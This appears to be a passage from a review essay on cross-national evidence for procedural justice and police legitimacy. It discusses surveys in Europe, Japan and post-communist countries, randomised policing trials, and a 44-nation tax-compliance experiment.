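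This is the clearest Chinese evidence that fair treatment itself raises legitimacy, because the researchers decided who read about it. Respondents also didn't have to criticise their own government, though some may have guessed which country W stood for. But reading about Mr Zhang is very different from meeting an officer, and none of the stories was about crime. The results in the stories never varied, so the experiment can't show whether people would have cared more about results than fair treatment.

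Readers of the stories could also rely on the figures they were given, which residents judging their own police can't always do. Xu (2017), in *Legitimization Imperative*, used published crime reports, victim surveys, interviews with police and fieldwork to study how official crime statistics are produced in Guangzhou, a large city in southern China. He describes the figures as manufactured and links this to the authorities' need for legitimacy. People who rate the police as effective may be drawing on their own experience, on what neighbours tell them or on announcements of falling crime. If the announcements influence these ratings, the police can gain legitimacy by reporting that crime has fallen, whether or not it has.

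## Europe and Japan: one set of questions in thirty countries

The researchers who worked in Accra, Lahore, São Paulo and Shanghai chose their own questions, so their results may differ because of the questionnaires. Jackson counts five ways researchers have measured police legitimacy, from a single question about trust to scales with four parts. Two of the largest comparisons, each covering nearly thirty countries in Africa or Asia, used the single question. The main predictors they reported included satisfaction with democracy, age and exposure to the media, which don't help decide between fairness and results.

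In 2010 the European Social Survey, an academic survey that interviews random samples of people across the continent, asked respondents in 28 countries the same questions about the police and courts. Using the same questions removes one source of confusion, but comparing countries also requires that the answers reflect the same attitude in each one, which statisticians call measurement equivalence. A question about "duty" may lack it if the translated word has a different meaning.

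### The 2010 survey

In *The drivers of police legitimacy*, Hough, Jackson and Bradford (2013) reported early results from 52,041 interviews in 26 of the countries. They and their colleagues had written the 45 questions specifically to test Tyler's theory, and interviewers asked them face to face in about 20 minutes. The countries included Russia and Israel, so "European" is a loose description. The article also appeared in Spanish, as *¿De qué depende la legitimidad de la policía?*

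They divided legitimacy into obligation to obey, normative alignment and lawfulness, and measured lawfulness by asking how often the police take bribes. The table shows which countries gave the most and least favourable answers to four of the questions.

| Question | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the police treat people with respect? | Denmark, Finland, Norway, Spain | Ukraine, Russia, Israel |
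| Is it your duty to do what the police say, even if you disagree? | Denmark, Finland, Sweden, Cyprus | Russia, Ukraine, Slovenia |
| Do the police share your sense of right and wrong? | Denmark, France, Sweden, Norway | Estonia, Cyprus, Poland, Russia |
| How often do the police take bribes? | Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden | Ukraine, Russia, Bulgaria, Slovakia |

Cypriots were among the most willing to accept a duty to obey the police and among the least likely to think the police share their values. A single legitimacy score would have put them somewhere in the middle and hidden both facts.

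People across Europe gave similar answers when asked how quickly police would arrive if someone reported a violent crime near their home, but ratings of respect fell sharply towards the south and east, except in Spain. Differences in expected response times therefore can't explain much of the national variation in legitimacy. National wealth, or other kinds of effectiveness such as catching burglars, may still explain some of it.

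Averages show where people think well of the police but not why, so Hough and colleagues fitted the same model separately in each country. Fairness predicted obligation to obey in all 26 and was the strongest and most consistent predictor overall. Effectiveness predicted obligation in only some countries, notably the United Kingdom. Fairness was also the most important predictor of normative alignment. That relation was positive in every country, though generally weaker than the relation between fairness and obligation.

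Overlapping questions seem to have inflated several earlier results, but that last detail makes them a less likely explanation for the European ones. If overlap were the cause, fairness should have been most strongly related to alignment, since "the police treat people with respect" and "the police share my values" are both favourable judgements of the police. The obligation question asks whether people should do as they are told even when they don't see the reason, which has much less to do with how the police treat people.

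But fairness didn't outdo effectiveness in every country. Jackson later wrote that it did in most of them, and Hough and colleagues call it the strongest "and/or" the most consistent predictor. Lawfulness followed a different pattern. Fairness and effectiveness only weakly and inconsistently predicted whether people thought the police took bribes. Whether people thought the police treated rich and poor alike was a better predictor. Hough and colleagues suggest that people see bribery as a way for some to get more than their share. Their claim about the sources of legitimacy therefore covers two of legitimacy's three parts, but not lawfulness.

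They had not finished analysing cooperation when they wrote, but normative alignment had predicted it strongly in every country, and obligation to obey had done so in only some. Compliance was harder to analyse because the survey's questions about people's own offences worked badly. They had results only for the United Kingdom, which Jackson, Kuha and colleagues (2012) also discuss in *Policing by consent*. Britons who thought buying stolen goods was wrong, or who felt aligned with the police, were less likely to admit having done it. Those who believed officers and judges take bribes were more likely to admit buying stolen goods. Perceived police effectiveness and the perceived risk of getting caught had smaller effects in the expected direction. Tyler found a similar order in Chicago, with morality first and deterrence well behind, but the British result rests on one minor crime.

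### Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden

Other researchers analyzed the interviews from single countries in more detail. *Police legitimacy*, an analysis of 1,442 Dutch respondents, found that fairness was more strongly related to legitimacy than effectiveness or distributive fairness was. In Belgium, however, *The Roots and Routes to Compliance and Citizens' Cooperation* (Van Damme, 2013) found "little evidence" for the theory.

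Van Damme's Belgian result probably differs from that of Hough and colleagues, who found Belgium to be one of the 26 countries in which fairness significantly predicted obligation to obey, because the two articles tested different amounts of the theory. Hough and colleagues' strongest findings concern the first link, from fairness to legitimacy, while Van Damme also tried to explain compliance and cooperation. The survey was weak on compliance everywhere, and obligation predicted cooperation in only some countries, so a test that requires every link to hold is more likely to fail. *The impact of police contact on trust and police legitimacy in Belgium* reports a later survey in Ghent that again supported the first link. It treats obligation as a result of normative alignment, which fairness predicted more strongly than effectiveness did.

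The full theory fitted Swedish respondents better. In *Why do Swedes cooperate with the police?*, Van Damme, Pauwels and Svensson arranged the attitudes in a chain. According to Jackson's summary, trust in police fairness predicted alignment, which predicted obligation, which predicted willingness to cooperate. Hamilton's warning applies here, because other orders might fit the answers equally well. Someone might want to help the police because she feels they are on her side, and not out of duty.

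### The thirty-country study

*Why do people cooperate with the police and criminal courts?*, a more recent paper in *Criminology*, is the widest test of the theory. Jackson, Jouni Kuha, Bradford and Hough used nationally representative surveys from thirty countries in Europe and beyond. Jackson has deposited the manuscript and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, as *Supplementary materials and code* (2025), so other researchers can rerun the models.

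The thirty countries are probably the 28 in the 2010 survey plus the United States and South Africa, because the total matches and Jackson and Bradford had used a similar set to argue against Tankebe's definition of legitimacy. If so, most of the interviews took place about fifteen years before the article came out.

The study compared two explanations of why people say they would cooperate with the police. The normative explanation relied on fairness and legitimacy. The instrumental one relied on police effectiveness and fear of crime, since someone afraid of burglars has a selfish reason to help the police catch them. The normative explanation did better in most of the thirty countries, and fairness was consistently the strongest predictor of legitimacy.

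There were exceptions, in which the instrumental explanation did at least as well. They are less of a problem for the theory than they seem, because New York in 2001 might also have been an exception if the researchers had added up the indirect effects.

How researchers count indirect effects also matters for the thirty-country finding. If results produce legitimacy and legitimacy produces cooperation, as seemed to happen in the Chinese city Sun studied, a researcher who counts legitimacy as a normative motive will credit norms with cooperation that results produced. This risk is smaller in Europe than in China, because fairness was the main source of legitimacy in Europe. It is probably greatest in countries where effectiveness matters almost as much as fairness.

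The choice of countries limits the result more. If the thirty are the ones the numbers suggest, the only African country is South Africa, where the team's own earlier survey had found an unusual emphasis on effectiveness. Ghana, Nigeria, Pakistan and China are missing. The study is strong evidence that the American findings, which Hamilton doubted would apply abroad, hold in most of Europe, but it can't overturn findings from Accra or Lahore.

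### Police as representatives of a group

The study's most original finding is that fairness was an especially strong predictor of legitimacy in countries where most people regard the police as fair and inclusive. Roché and Oberwittler (2018) had complained that researchers who study encounters between officers and individuals neglect national conditions, and that the theory may not suit every country. The study's finding gives researchers a way to predict where the theory should work best.

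The explanation builds on Tyler's idea that people read fair treatment as a sign of their standing in a group. A police officer represents a group, perhaps the nation or the law-abiding community. A driver learns whether he is a member in good standing from whether she listens to him and explains her decision or sneers at him. Someone who feels that he belongs tends to adopt the group's rules as his own, including the rule that its officers have a right to be obeyed and deserve help.

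The argument depends on the driver wanting to belong to the group the officer represents. If he thinks the police work for a ruling party, another ethnic group or themselves, he learns little from an officer's politeness about where he stands with people who matter to him. He may appreciate the courtesy without seeing the officer's authority as more legitimate. Fair treatment should therefore raise legitimacy less in countries where many people see the police this way.

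Attachment to the group may also protect the legitimacy of the police when they behave badly. *The dog that never quite barked* (2016), a chapter drawing on a survey of England and Wales, uses the link between identity and legitimacy to help explain why scandals there have not destroyed the public's belief in the police.

When people give similar answers about police fairness, the coefficient on fairness should shrink, as may have happened in the risky neighbourhoods of Trinidad. The thirty-country study found stronger effects where good opinions of the police are common. That makes its result more convincing, because uniform answers are unlikely to have produced the pattern and may even have hidden part of it.

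The result is also a problem for the threshold explanation of the Lahore findings. If effectiveness matters less in rich countries because people there take it for granted, fairness should matter least in Denmark, but the new finding suggests the opposite. Both explanations could still be true if effectiveness and fairness work differently. People may notice effective policing mainly when it fails, but read something into how respectfully an officer treats them at every encounter. That difference needs its own argument, though, and the group explanation provides one only for fairness.

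The evidence for the group explanation is indirect. The researchers use a widespread view that the police are fair and inclusive as a proxy for the police's standing as a group authority, but that view may reflect other things too. Countries with well-regarded police also tend to be rich, honestly governed and safe, and fairness might matter more there for any of those reasons. Pooled studies find a closer link between fairness and legitimacy in more developed countries. The surveys cover tens of thousands of people but only thirty countries, which is too few to separate that many related explanations.

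Surveys of minorities within one country are another test, since national wealth and government are the same for everyone. Jackson describes a survey of Muslims in London about the policing of terrorism. Respondents who felt that the police unfairly targeted their community saw the police as less legitimate, which fits the group explanation. But fair treatment by officers and government efforts to involve the community in making policy were key predictors of willingness to help the police, while legitimacy did not predict it. Among Arabic-speaking people in Australia, trust in the police was also a key predictor of willingness to help with both ordinary crime and terrorism. Fair treatment evidently mattered to people who had reasons to doubt that the police represented them. It may matter most to people who are unsure whether they belong and least to people who have stopped caring about belonging,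 so it is probably too simple to say that fairness counts for less among outsiders.

### Post-communist countries

Baćak and Apel (2021), in *Police fairness and legitimacy across the post-communist divide in Europe*, expected police fairness to have strong effects in Eastern Europe because of its history of communist policing. Communist police existed partly to protect the ruling party, with secret services and large networks of informers, and some of their officers kept senior posts after 1989. This history could also be a reason to expect weak effects, but Baćak and Apel reasoned that people who expect the worst from the police learn more from an encounter and are surprised by decent treatment.

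They used 51,340 interviews from the 2010 survey, leaving out Israel and Cyprus, and compared 11 post-communist countries with 15 established democracies. They counted Germany, including the former East, as an established democracy. They also counted Spain, Portugal and Greece, despite their past dictatorships, because those countries had had since the 1970s to reform their police. Respondents said whether the police had stopped or approached them in the past two years and, if so, how satisfied they were with their treatment.

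People in the established democracies had more contact with the police and were more satisfied with that contact. The share who had contact ranged from 16 per cent in Bulgaria to 50 per cent in Finland, and satisfaction was lowest in Ukraine and highest in Sweden.

Encounters with the police were also associated with larger differences in opinion of them in the post-communist east than in the established democracies. In the established democracies, people who were very dissatisfied with an encounter rated the fairness of the police 0.68 standard deviations lower than people with no contact did. In the east, the gap was 0.89. The equivalent gap in legitimacy ratings was nearly 50 per cent larger in the east. The difference between very dissatisfied and very satisfied people was more than 50 per cent larger in the east for both ratings. Among people who were very satisfied, the two regions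 no longer differed significantly in how fair they thought the police were. The regional differences in the strength of these associations remained after Baćak and Apel controlled for each country's murder rate, income and inequality.

This seems to contradict the group explanation, because how officers treated people apparently mattered more where the police had a worse reputation. But the two studies measure different links. Baćak and Apel look at people's opinions after an encounter with the police, while the thirty-country study measures how closely legitimacy follows people's general opinion of police fairness. A Bulgarian who expects rudeness may think much better of police manners after a pleasant stop and still not conclude that the police have a right to her obedience.

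If that were the full explanation, the east's extra sensitivity to encounters should be smaller for legitimacy than for fairness, because a weak second link would dampen it. Instead, the extra sensitivity was nearly a half for legitimacy and about a third for fairness, so the two findings remain in some tension.

The scores aren't ideal for settling the matter, because Baćak and Apel's "fairness" combines fair treatment with even-handedness and effectiveness, and their "legitimacy" includes beliefs about bribery. A driver who had to bribe an officer to let him go will report both a bad encounter and a corrupt police force, which would strengthen the link in countries where roadside bribes are common. People who already disliked the police may also have been less satisfied with the same encounter. Baćak and Apel call their analysis descriptive and exploratory and don't claim to have found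 causes.

Other eastern surveys also support the first link of Tyler's chain. Reisig, Tankebe and Meško gave questionnaires to 683 people aged 18 or over at six Slovenian high schools and found that perceived fairness correlated strongly with legitimacy. Slovenia had been among the countries where people felt the least duty to obey the police.

The evidence from Ukraine is mixed on the later links. In *Applying Tyler's Process-Based Model of Legitimacy in a Developing Country*, Peacock (2018) analysed a survey from 2013, shortly before protests drove out President Viktor Yanukovych, and found that legitimacy did not mediate the relation between fairness and willingness to cooperate. He sees the same failure in Ghana, Jamaica and China, though Sun and colleagues thought their Chinese data largely supported Tyler. Hough and colleagues had found that normative alignment predicted cooperation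 in every country of the 2010 survey, including Ukraine. Peacock based his questions on Sunshine and Tyler's older scales, so the results may differ because the surveys measured different parts of legitimacy.

Postmaterialism, a set of values that puts self-expression and a say in public life ahead of economic and physical security, did predict cooperation in Ukraine. Peacock takes this as a sign that shared values motivate people to help the police, even though the standard legitimacy questions don't detect those values. The finding could equally mean that people who enjoy civic life volunteer for things, including helping the police, whatever they think of officers.

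Ukrainians also hardly distinguished police fairness from effectiveness, and their ratings of the two were much more closely linked than in western surveys. Peacock argues that where officers commonly ignore the public or work with criminals, an officer who simply does his job seems both effective and fair.

This problem of measurement equivalence undermines the comparison at the centre of the debate. A regression separates the effects of two predictors using people who are high on one and low on the other. If the correlation between fairness and effectiveness is 0.5, the margin of error around each coefficient is about 1.15 times as wide as it would be if the two were unrelated. If the correlation is 0.9, it is about 2.3 times as wide, and small changes in the sample can determine which predictor appears stronger. A ranking of fairness above effectiveness is therefore less reliable in Ukraine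 than in Denmark, even when the questions are identical.

### Japan

Japan is rich and democratic, with little crime and a competent police force. The threshold explanation, the danger explanation and Hamilton's doubts about poor or unstable countries all imply that the American results should hold there. Tsushima and Hamai (2015) asked a national sample of Japanese people similar questions and found only part of the American pattern.

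Jackson's review lists the survey among the few that measure legitimacy and its sources in the same way as the European ones. According to Jackson, fairness predicted normative alignment more strongly than effectiveness did, while effectiveness was the stronger predictor of obligation to obey. Neither of these two parts of legitimacy predicted whether people would report a crime or give the police information.

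Lahore had nearly the opposite split. People there based their trust mainly on effectiveness, and their sense of obligation at least as much on fairness as on effectiveness. No single ranking of countries by development, crime or police quality can explain both patterns. If effectiveness matters only until the police become competent, it should barely matter in Japan.

Tsushima and Hamai suggest that the idea of a citizen's duty to obey the police doesn't translate neatly into Japanese society. Respondents may have understood the question about duty as asking whether it is sensible to do as officers say, and based their answers on how competent the officers are. That would explain why effectiveness predicted obligation, and perhaps why obligation didn't predict cooperation. It would not explain why normative alignment didn't predict cooperation either, because the questions about alignment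 don't mention duty.

Their second suggestion is that informal supervision and disapproval by other people do more than the police to keep Japan's crime low. If so, someone who reports a break-in may do it because neighbours or colleagues expect it, and her opinion of the police may matter little. In Shanghai, too, willingness to help depended partly on trust between neighbours.

A third possibility is statistical. Nearly everyone in the survey said they would cooperate, which leaves little variation for any predictor to explain. In an invented example, 500 people in each of three countries see the police as highly legitimate and 500 do not. The first group's odds of saying they would report a crime are about 2.3 or 2.4 times the second group's in all three countries, so by that measure legitimacy matters about equally. The countries differ only in how willing people are overall.

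| Invented data | Would report: high legitimacy | Would report: low legitimacy | Share willing overall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 350 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Second country | 485 of 500 | 465 of 500 | 95% | 0.09 |
| Third country | 497 of 500 | 493 of 500 | 99% | 0.04 |

With 1,000 respondents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.06 to be statistically significant. The researcher would report a clear relation in the first country, a faint one in the second and none in the third.

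Answers have to be very uniform to hide a relation completely. In a large national sample, a link as strong as the one in New York should still be detectable even if 95 per cent of people gave the same answer. "Most" Japanese respondents expressed a strong willingness to help, which could describe the second country or one much closer to the first. The best check would be whether anything else predicted cooperation in the same data. Uniform answers weaken every predictor, so if age or fear of crime had a clear effect and legitimacy had none, the statistical explanation would fail.

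Even if it succeeds, it changes the practical meaning of the result less than one might expect. In the first invented country, turning a sceptic into a believer raises the chance that she will report a crime by 20 percentage points. In the third, the gain is less than one point. Legitimacy can have the same statistical effect in both countries, but the police in the third would get almost no extra reports by earning more of it.

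A better survey would include questions about help that is harder to give. Almost anyone will promise to report a burglary, but fewer would identify a colleague as a suspect or testify against a neighbour, so the answers would vary enough to show whether legitimacy makes a difference. The European questionnaire did this to a small extent, with questions about whether people would identify a suspect and serve on a jury.

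## Experiments on police fairness and tax enforcement in several countries

Almost all the evidence from Accra, Lahore, São Paulo and Japan comes from surveys that asked people once what they thought of the police. These surveys can't show that fair treatment produces legitimacy, because people who already like the police are likely to rate officers highly on manners, competence and rightful authority.

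Including both fairness and effectiveness in a regression doesn't remove this problem. In a hypothetical country, neither affects legitimacy, and people's answers to all three sets of questions simply reflect how much they like the police. Liking has a correlation of 0.8 with the fairness answers, 0.7 with the legitimacy answers and 0.6 with the effectiveness answers. A researcher who regresses legitimacy on fairness and effectiveness without measuring liking will find coefficients of 0.47 for fairness and 0.20 for effectiveness. That would appear to clearly support the normative account, and it isn't far from the New York result of 2001. If the wording in a second country made the effectiveness questions the better measure of liking, the ranking would reverse and look more like the Lahore result, but the true effects would be zero in both countries. Real surveys probably mix true effects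 with spurious ones like these, and one round of interviews can't show in what proportion.

Interviewing people twice, as Tyler did in Chicago, lets the researcher allow for their earlier opinions. But residents who had a bad encounter between the interviews may differ from the others, for example in how they speak to officers. An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random which drivers meet a courteous officer. On average, the two groups will like the police equally beforehand, so a clear difference in their opinions afterwards is probably due to the courtesy.

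### Nagin and Telep's dispute with Tyler

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep debated Tyler on this problem in volume 13 of the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017). They accepted the survey findings that people who think the police treat them fairly see the police as more legitimate, and that, with a few exceptions, people who see the police as legitimate report more compliance. But they argued that nobody had shown that legitimacy and compliance rise when a police force changes its policies and its officers actually treat people more fairly.

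Tyler conceded that policing research of this kind was scarce. He thought large literatures in social psychology and management made it likely that training can change how officers behave, that better practices can make the police seem fairer, and that reforms inside a police force can motivate officers to treat the public better. He considered this enough to go ahead with. Nagin and Telep replied that they agreed with Tyler about the state of the evidence and disagreed mainly about how to describe it to policy makers. They wanted to be open about its weakness.

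Findings from workplaces may not carry over to policing. An employee deals with the same manager every day and has good reason to care about the manager's opinion of her, but many people go years without speaking to a police officer, judging by Baćak and Apel's figures for Europe.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, later explained that their objection went beyond the shortage of randomised trials. They argue that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, neighbours and family, so one or two polite encounters are unlikely to change them much. They also doubt that fairness can reduce crimes such as robbery and assault, because people accept the laws against them whatever they think of the police. That leaves more room for an effect on the minor rules that compliance surveys mostly cover. They found some encouraging results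 in newer research: training in fair treatment can change officers' attitudes, and community policing that includes it can improve opinions of the police. They still saw no good evidence of an effect on crime, though they consider fair treatment worth having for its own sake.

### Pooled results from police programmes

Trials existed before 2017. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Legitimacy in Policing*, pooled the ones they found in an April 2009 search. Of 963 studies on legitimacy or procedural fairness in policing, 30 met their conditions, and these contained 41 separate evaluations. The programme had to aim at raising legitimacy or use at least one ingredient of fairness, such as giving people a voice. Researchers also had to compare it with an alternative or with the period before it began.

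The review reports its results as odds ratios, where 1 means that the programme made no difference. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a number of people, assuming that 50 in every 100 would have answered favourably without the programme.

| Outcome | Evaluations | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Favourable answers per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with or confidence in the police | 29 | 1.75 (1.54 to 1.99) | 64 |
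| Compliance or cooperation | 8 | 1.62 (1.13 to 2.32) | 62 |
| Perceived fairness | 14 | 1.47 (1.16 to 1.86) | 60 |
| Legitimacy | 7 | 1.58 (0.85 to 2.95) | 61 |

Every effect is positive, but the effect on legitimacy is not statistically significant. With only seven evaluations, its plausible range runs from a small loss (46 people in 100) to a very large gain (75 in 100). Legitimacy matters most to Tyler's theory because it is the middle link in his chain, but it had the least evidence.

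The effect on later crime was slight (−0.07 standard deviations, with zero at the edge of the interval). People who had been through the programmes did not offend less, whether researchers used police records or the offenders' own accounts (0.03). Victims reported being victimised again less often (−0.13). Mazerolle and colleagues call that decrease large, but it is small by the usual conventions.

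Most of these programmes changed many things at once. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* (2013), the journal version of the review, marks 28 works as included in its pooled analysis. Nine of them evaluate Weed and Seed, an American programme that combined heavier law enforcement with social services in poor neighbourhoods. If residents of Akron or Seattle became more satisfied with the police, they may have liked the arrests, the services or the way officers spoke to them. Mazerolle and colleagues acknowledge that hardly any randomised experiments isolate the parts of such programmes. They still conclude that the type of programme matters less than the fair dialogue within it, which is more than their data can support.

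The listed places are in the United States, Britain and Australia, so the review also provides no evidence on whether the effect holds in Ghana or Pakistan.

### Scripts for a single encounter

Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, came much closer to isolating the effect of the conversation. Police in Queensland, Australia, set up roadblocks and breath-test drivers at random. The researchers randomly assigned 60 of these operations to either ordinary practice or a script that covered all four elements of procedural fairness.

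An ordinary breath test took 20 to 30 seconds. An officer told the driver how to blow into the device and, if the result was negative, let the driver go. Officers with the script greeted drivers, explained the operation, invited questions, thanked them for something they were doing right, such as wearing a seat belt, and handed them a community newsletter. More than 20,000 drivers passed through the two kinds of operation. Officers gave out 300 questionnaires at each scripted operation and 400 at each ordinary one, because the researchers feared that fewer drivers would reply after an ordinary test. The response rates were low and the same for both.

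Drivers who heard the script were 1.24 times as likely to say that their views on drinking and driving had changed. They were more satisfied with the officers by 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a typical driver in the script group was more satisfied than about 57 per cent of the other group. They also reported slightly more compliance, by 0.07 standard deviations, which puts the typical driver above about 53 per cent of the other group.

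These are small gains from a very small change, and a police force can repeat the change thousands of times. In a pilot, however, 300 scripted conversations filled a standard four-hour operation and tired the officers out.

*Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, an analysis by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, including Tyler, reports that the script also had officers tell drivers about deaths on the road. This was meant to show trustworthy motives, but it also informed drivers about the danger of drink-driving, so a driver might change his mind about drinking because of the death toll rather than the officer's politeness. CrimeSolutions, an American government database of crime programmes, rates the trial "Promising" and credits it with increasing compliance with the police. However, drivers reported their own compliance on a paper form, and nobody checked whether they drove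 sober the following month.

The Queensland team later repeated the trial in South Carolina, and other researchers tested fair treatment in traffic stops in Adana, Turkey. The Scottish replication, *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, is the most instructive because it went wrong. Researchers paired similar road policing units, randomly chose one of each pair to change its practice, and surveyed drivers before and after the change. During the road safety campaign of December 2013 and January 2014, officers in the chosen units worked from a checklist of key messages and gave drivers a leaflet.

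Drivers who met these officers felt less fairly treated than the comparison drivers. Their trust in the officers who stopped them and their satisfaction with the encounter also fell. The checklist had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on legitimacy.

One possible reason is that Queensland breath tests were so abrupt that almost any conversation was an improvement, whereas Scottish officers at ordinary vehicle stops may already have been talking to drivers in their own way. A checklist can also make officers sound insincere, which makes their motives seem less trustworthy. The campaign also came only eight months after Scotland merged its eight regional forces into one, when officers still identified with their old forces and their different ways of working. The trial shows that telling officers to be fair does not always make drivers feel fairly treated.

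The Scottish result is also awkward for the normative account. Drivers thought the encounter less fair but didn't see the police as less legitimate. If a single stop has much influence on legitimacy, it should be able to lower it as well as raise it.

A rough calculation shows why such trials struggle to detect effects on legitimacy and compliance. Suppose a script raises perceived fairness by 0.18 standard deviations, which was the gain in satisfaction in Queensland. Suppose also that legitimacy rises by half as much, and compliance by a fifth of the gain in legitimacy, which is about what the American surveys would suggest. Compliance would then rise by 0.018 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need replies from about 48,000 drivers in each group, and more if drivers at the same roadblock resemble one another. Detecting the 0.09 gain in legitimacy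 would take about 1,900 in each group.

If a trial of one short conversation finds no effect on compliance, that is only weak evidence against the normative account, which predicts an effect too small to detect. It is stronger evidence against the idea that police can cut crime by giving officers a script. Neither roadside trial tests the instrumental account, because drivers who heard the script were no more likely to be caught than other drivers, and their neighbourhoods were no safer. A trial could test both accounts by also telling some randomly chosen drivers how many drunk drivers the roadblocks catch.

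### Community policing in six countries

A lasting change to policing in a whole neighbourhood should be more likely to affect legitimacy than a half-minute conversation. In community policing, the best-known reform of this kind, officers patrol on foot, hold public meetings and try to solve the problems residents raise. It spread from American cities, helped by good results in Chicago in the 1990s, and police now practise it on six continents.

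Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime*, ran coordinated trials with police in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. In each country they randomly chose some areas for more community policing and left others as they were. The treated areas held about nine million people, though the article gives the number of these areas as 516 in one place and 707 in another. The teams then interviewed 18,382 residents and 874 officers, using the same measures everywhere, and collected crime records from the police. They had published their analysis plan in advance so that they couldn't choose the results they liked.

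Attendance in the table is the share of residents of treated areas who said they had been to a meeting.

| Site | Trust the police | Frequency of meetings | Had heard of the meetings | Had attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Catarina state, Brazil | 79% | Twice a year | 8% | 6% |
| Medellín, Colombia | 47% | Every three months | 37% | 8% |
| Monrovia, Liberia | 46% | Every two months | 41% | 31% |
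| Two districts of Punjab, Pakistan | 23% | Monthly | 5% | Not asked |
| Sorsogon province, Philippines | 86% | Small-group talks on patrol | 25% | 16% |
| Rural Uganda | 62% | Twice a year | 45% | 35% |

The reform had no detectable effect on any of the main outcomes in any of the six countries. Residents were no less likely to become victims of crime, felt no safer, and did not report more crimes or pass on more tips. Pooling the six trials, Blair and colleagues can rule out a fall in victimisation of more than 0.078 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Opinions of the police rose by 0.051 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. They also found no benefit among particular groups, such as people in low-crime areas or people who already trusted the police.

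Other researchers proposed that danger or distrust stops people from valuing fairness, to explain the results of the country surveys. If so, the reform should have worked better among safe or trusting residents. It didn't, but it reached too few people to show such a difference.

The police had done much less than they promised. Residents of treated areas didn't report seeing significantly more foot patrols. In Brazil officers failed to hold meetings in 11 of the places chosen for them by lottery. In Pakistan the typical officer moved to another post after a month, and the police followed up fewer than a quarter of the problems residents chose at the meetings. The law didn't allow the police to act by themselves on many of those problems, such as domestic abuse and harassment. One officer there complained of his station chief that "instead of helping us implement the agreed actions, he ignores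 them". Commanders in the Philippines told officers that murder, drugs and the local insurgency came before the smaller matters residents raised.

Monrovia, Liberia's capital, provides the strongest test because the police there carried out far more of the plan. On an index of the police contact and meetings that residents noticed, treated areas scored 1.66 standard deviations higher than untreated areas, compared with a difference of less than 0.45 at every other site. Nearly a third of Monrovia's residents had attended a meeting, a share similar to that reached by Chicago's famous programme. Earlier trials in rural Liberia had involved only brief household visits, or four or five town meetings over 14 months.

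Residents of the treated areas of Monrovia rated the police's intentions 0.76 standard deviations higher, but cooperation did not increase. Because trustworthy motives are one ingredient of fairness, this is the most direct evidence from a poor country against the later links of the normative chain, though it comes from one city and one secondary measure. In Pakistan, perceived intentions improved even more, by 1.32 standard deviations, which is hard to believe when only 5 per cent of residents had heard of the meetings and casts some doubt on the measure. The gain in perceived intentions across all six countries was not significant.

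How much we can learn about the two accounts from the null result depends on what the police changed. They gave residents more opportunity to speak, the ingredient of fairness that mattered so much to the drivers in Chicago's traffic courts, but they rarely acted on what they heard. The instrumental account predicts that residents will not cooperate more with police who listen and then do nothing, and they did not. Blair and colleagues reason similarly, since in their theory residents weigh the trouble and risk of helping the police against what they expect in return.

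Supporters of the normative account can reasonably reply that most residents never went to a meeting, and because the surveys covered everyone, the average could easily hide an effect on the people officers listened to. People may also take inaction as a sign that the police were only pretending to listen, and so see them as less fair. The programmes lasted between 6 and 17 months, which is short compared with a lifetime of bad experience. But these police forces had volunteered for the reform and had researchers working with them, so forces that adopt it without such help are unlikely to do better.

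The trials also don't show what would happen if the police delivered results, because crime didn't fall. Blair and colleagues reviewed 43 earlier randomised trials that offer some evidence. Problem-oriented policing, in which officers analyse and tackle the causes of recurring crimes, usually reduced crime, typically by about 0.25 standard deviations. More visible policing reduced crime in 13 of 26 results. But on balance, a greater police presence did little to change what people thought of the police. If that is right, it also counts against the instrumental account, at least the version in which safer streets produce legitimacy. However, about three-quarters of these trials took place in the United States, Britain and Australia, where, according to the threshold explanation, results should matter least to legitimacy.

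### Trust and punishment in 44 countries

Tax collection provides a test outside policing. People can evade some taxes with little risk of being caught, so governments rely on willingness to pay as well as on audits. The economic psychologist Erich Kirchler and his colleagues describe two ways to get people to pay. An authority can win their trust by seeming benevolent and working for the common good, or it can have the power to detect and punish evasion. Trust should lead people to pay because they think they ought to, which is close to the normative account. Under the instrumental account, which corresponds to power, they should pay out of fear.

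Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations*, varied trust and power in an experiment with 14,509 university students from countries including Ghana, Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil, China, Japan and the United States. Students read about an imaginary country called Varosia, with the same size and population as their own, and imagined running a small business there. The invented setting kept their opinions of their own government out of their answers, much as "Country W" did in the Chinese experiment on explanations.

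Each student read one of four descriptions, assigned at random, in which the authorities were either trusted or untrusted and either powerful or weak. Trusted authorities were open about their work, gave free tax advice and cared what people thought, while untrusted authorities did none of this. Powerful authorities had a large budget, caught evaders and fined them heavily, while the reverse was true of weak ones. Students then rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how likely they would be to pay honestly, to what extent they would pay to support the state and other citizens (voluntary compliance), and to what extent they would pay because of the punishments (enforced compliance).

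The table gives the change in points on that scale.

| Change in the description | Intention to pay honestly | Voluntary compliance | Enforced compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust, when power is low | +1.43 | +0.85 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| More trust, when power is high | +1.06 | +1.33 | −0.15 |
| More power, when trust is low | +1.64 | −0.26 | +2.63 |
| More power, when trust is high | +1.28 | +0.22 | +2.41 |

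Trust and power both raised the intention to pay taxes, by about 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations respectively. Each added less when the other was already present, although the researchers had expected punishment to work better when a trusted authority used it.

Their guess was right about motives, however. Heavier enforcement slightly weakened students' willingness to pay for the common good when they read about an untrusted authority, but strengthened it when they read about a trusted one. Perhaps people see fines from a decent authority as protection against cheats, and fines from a bad one as more bad treatment.

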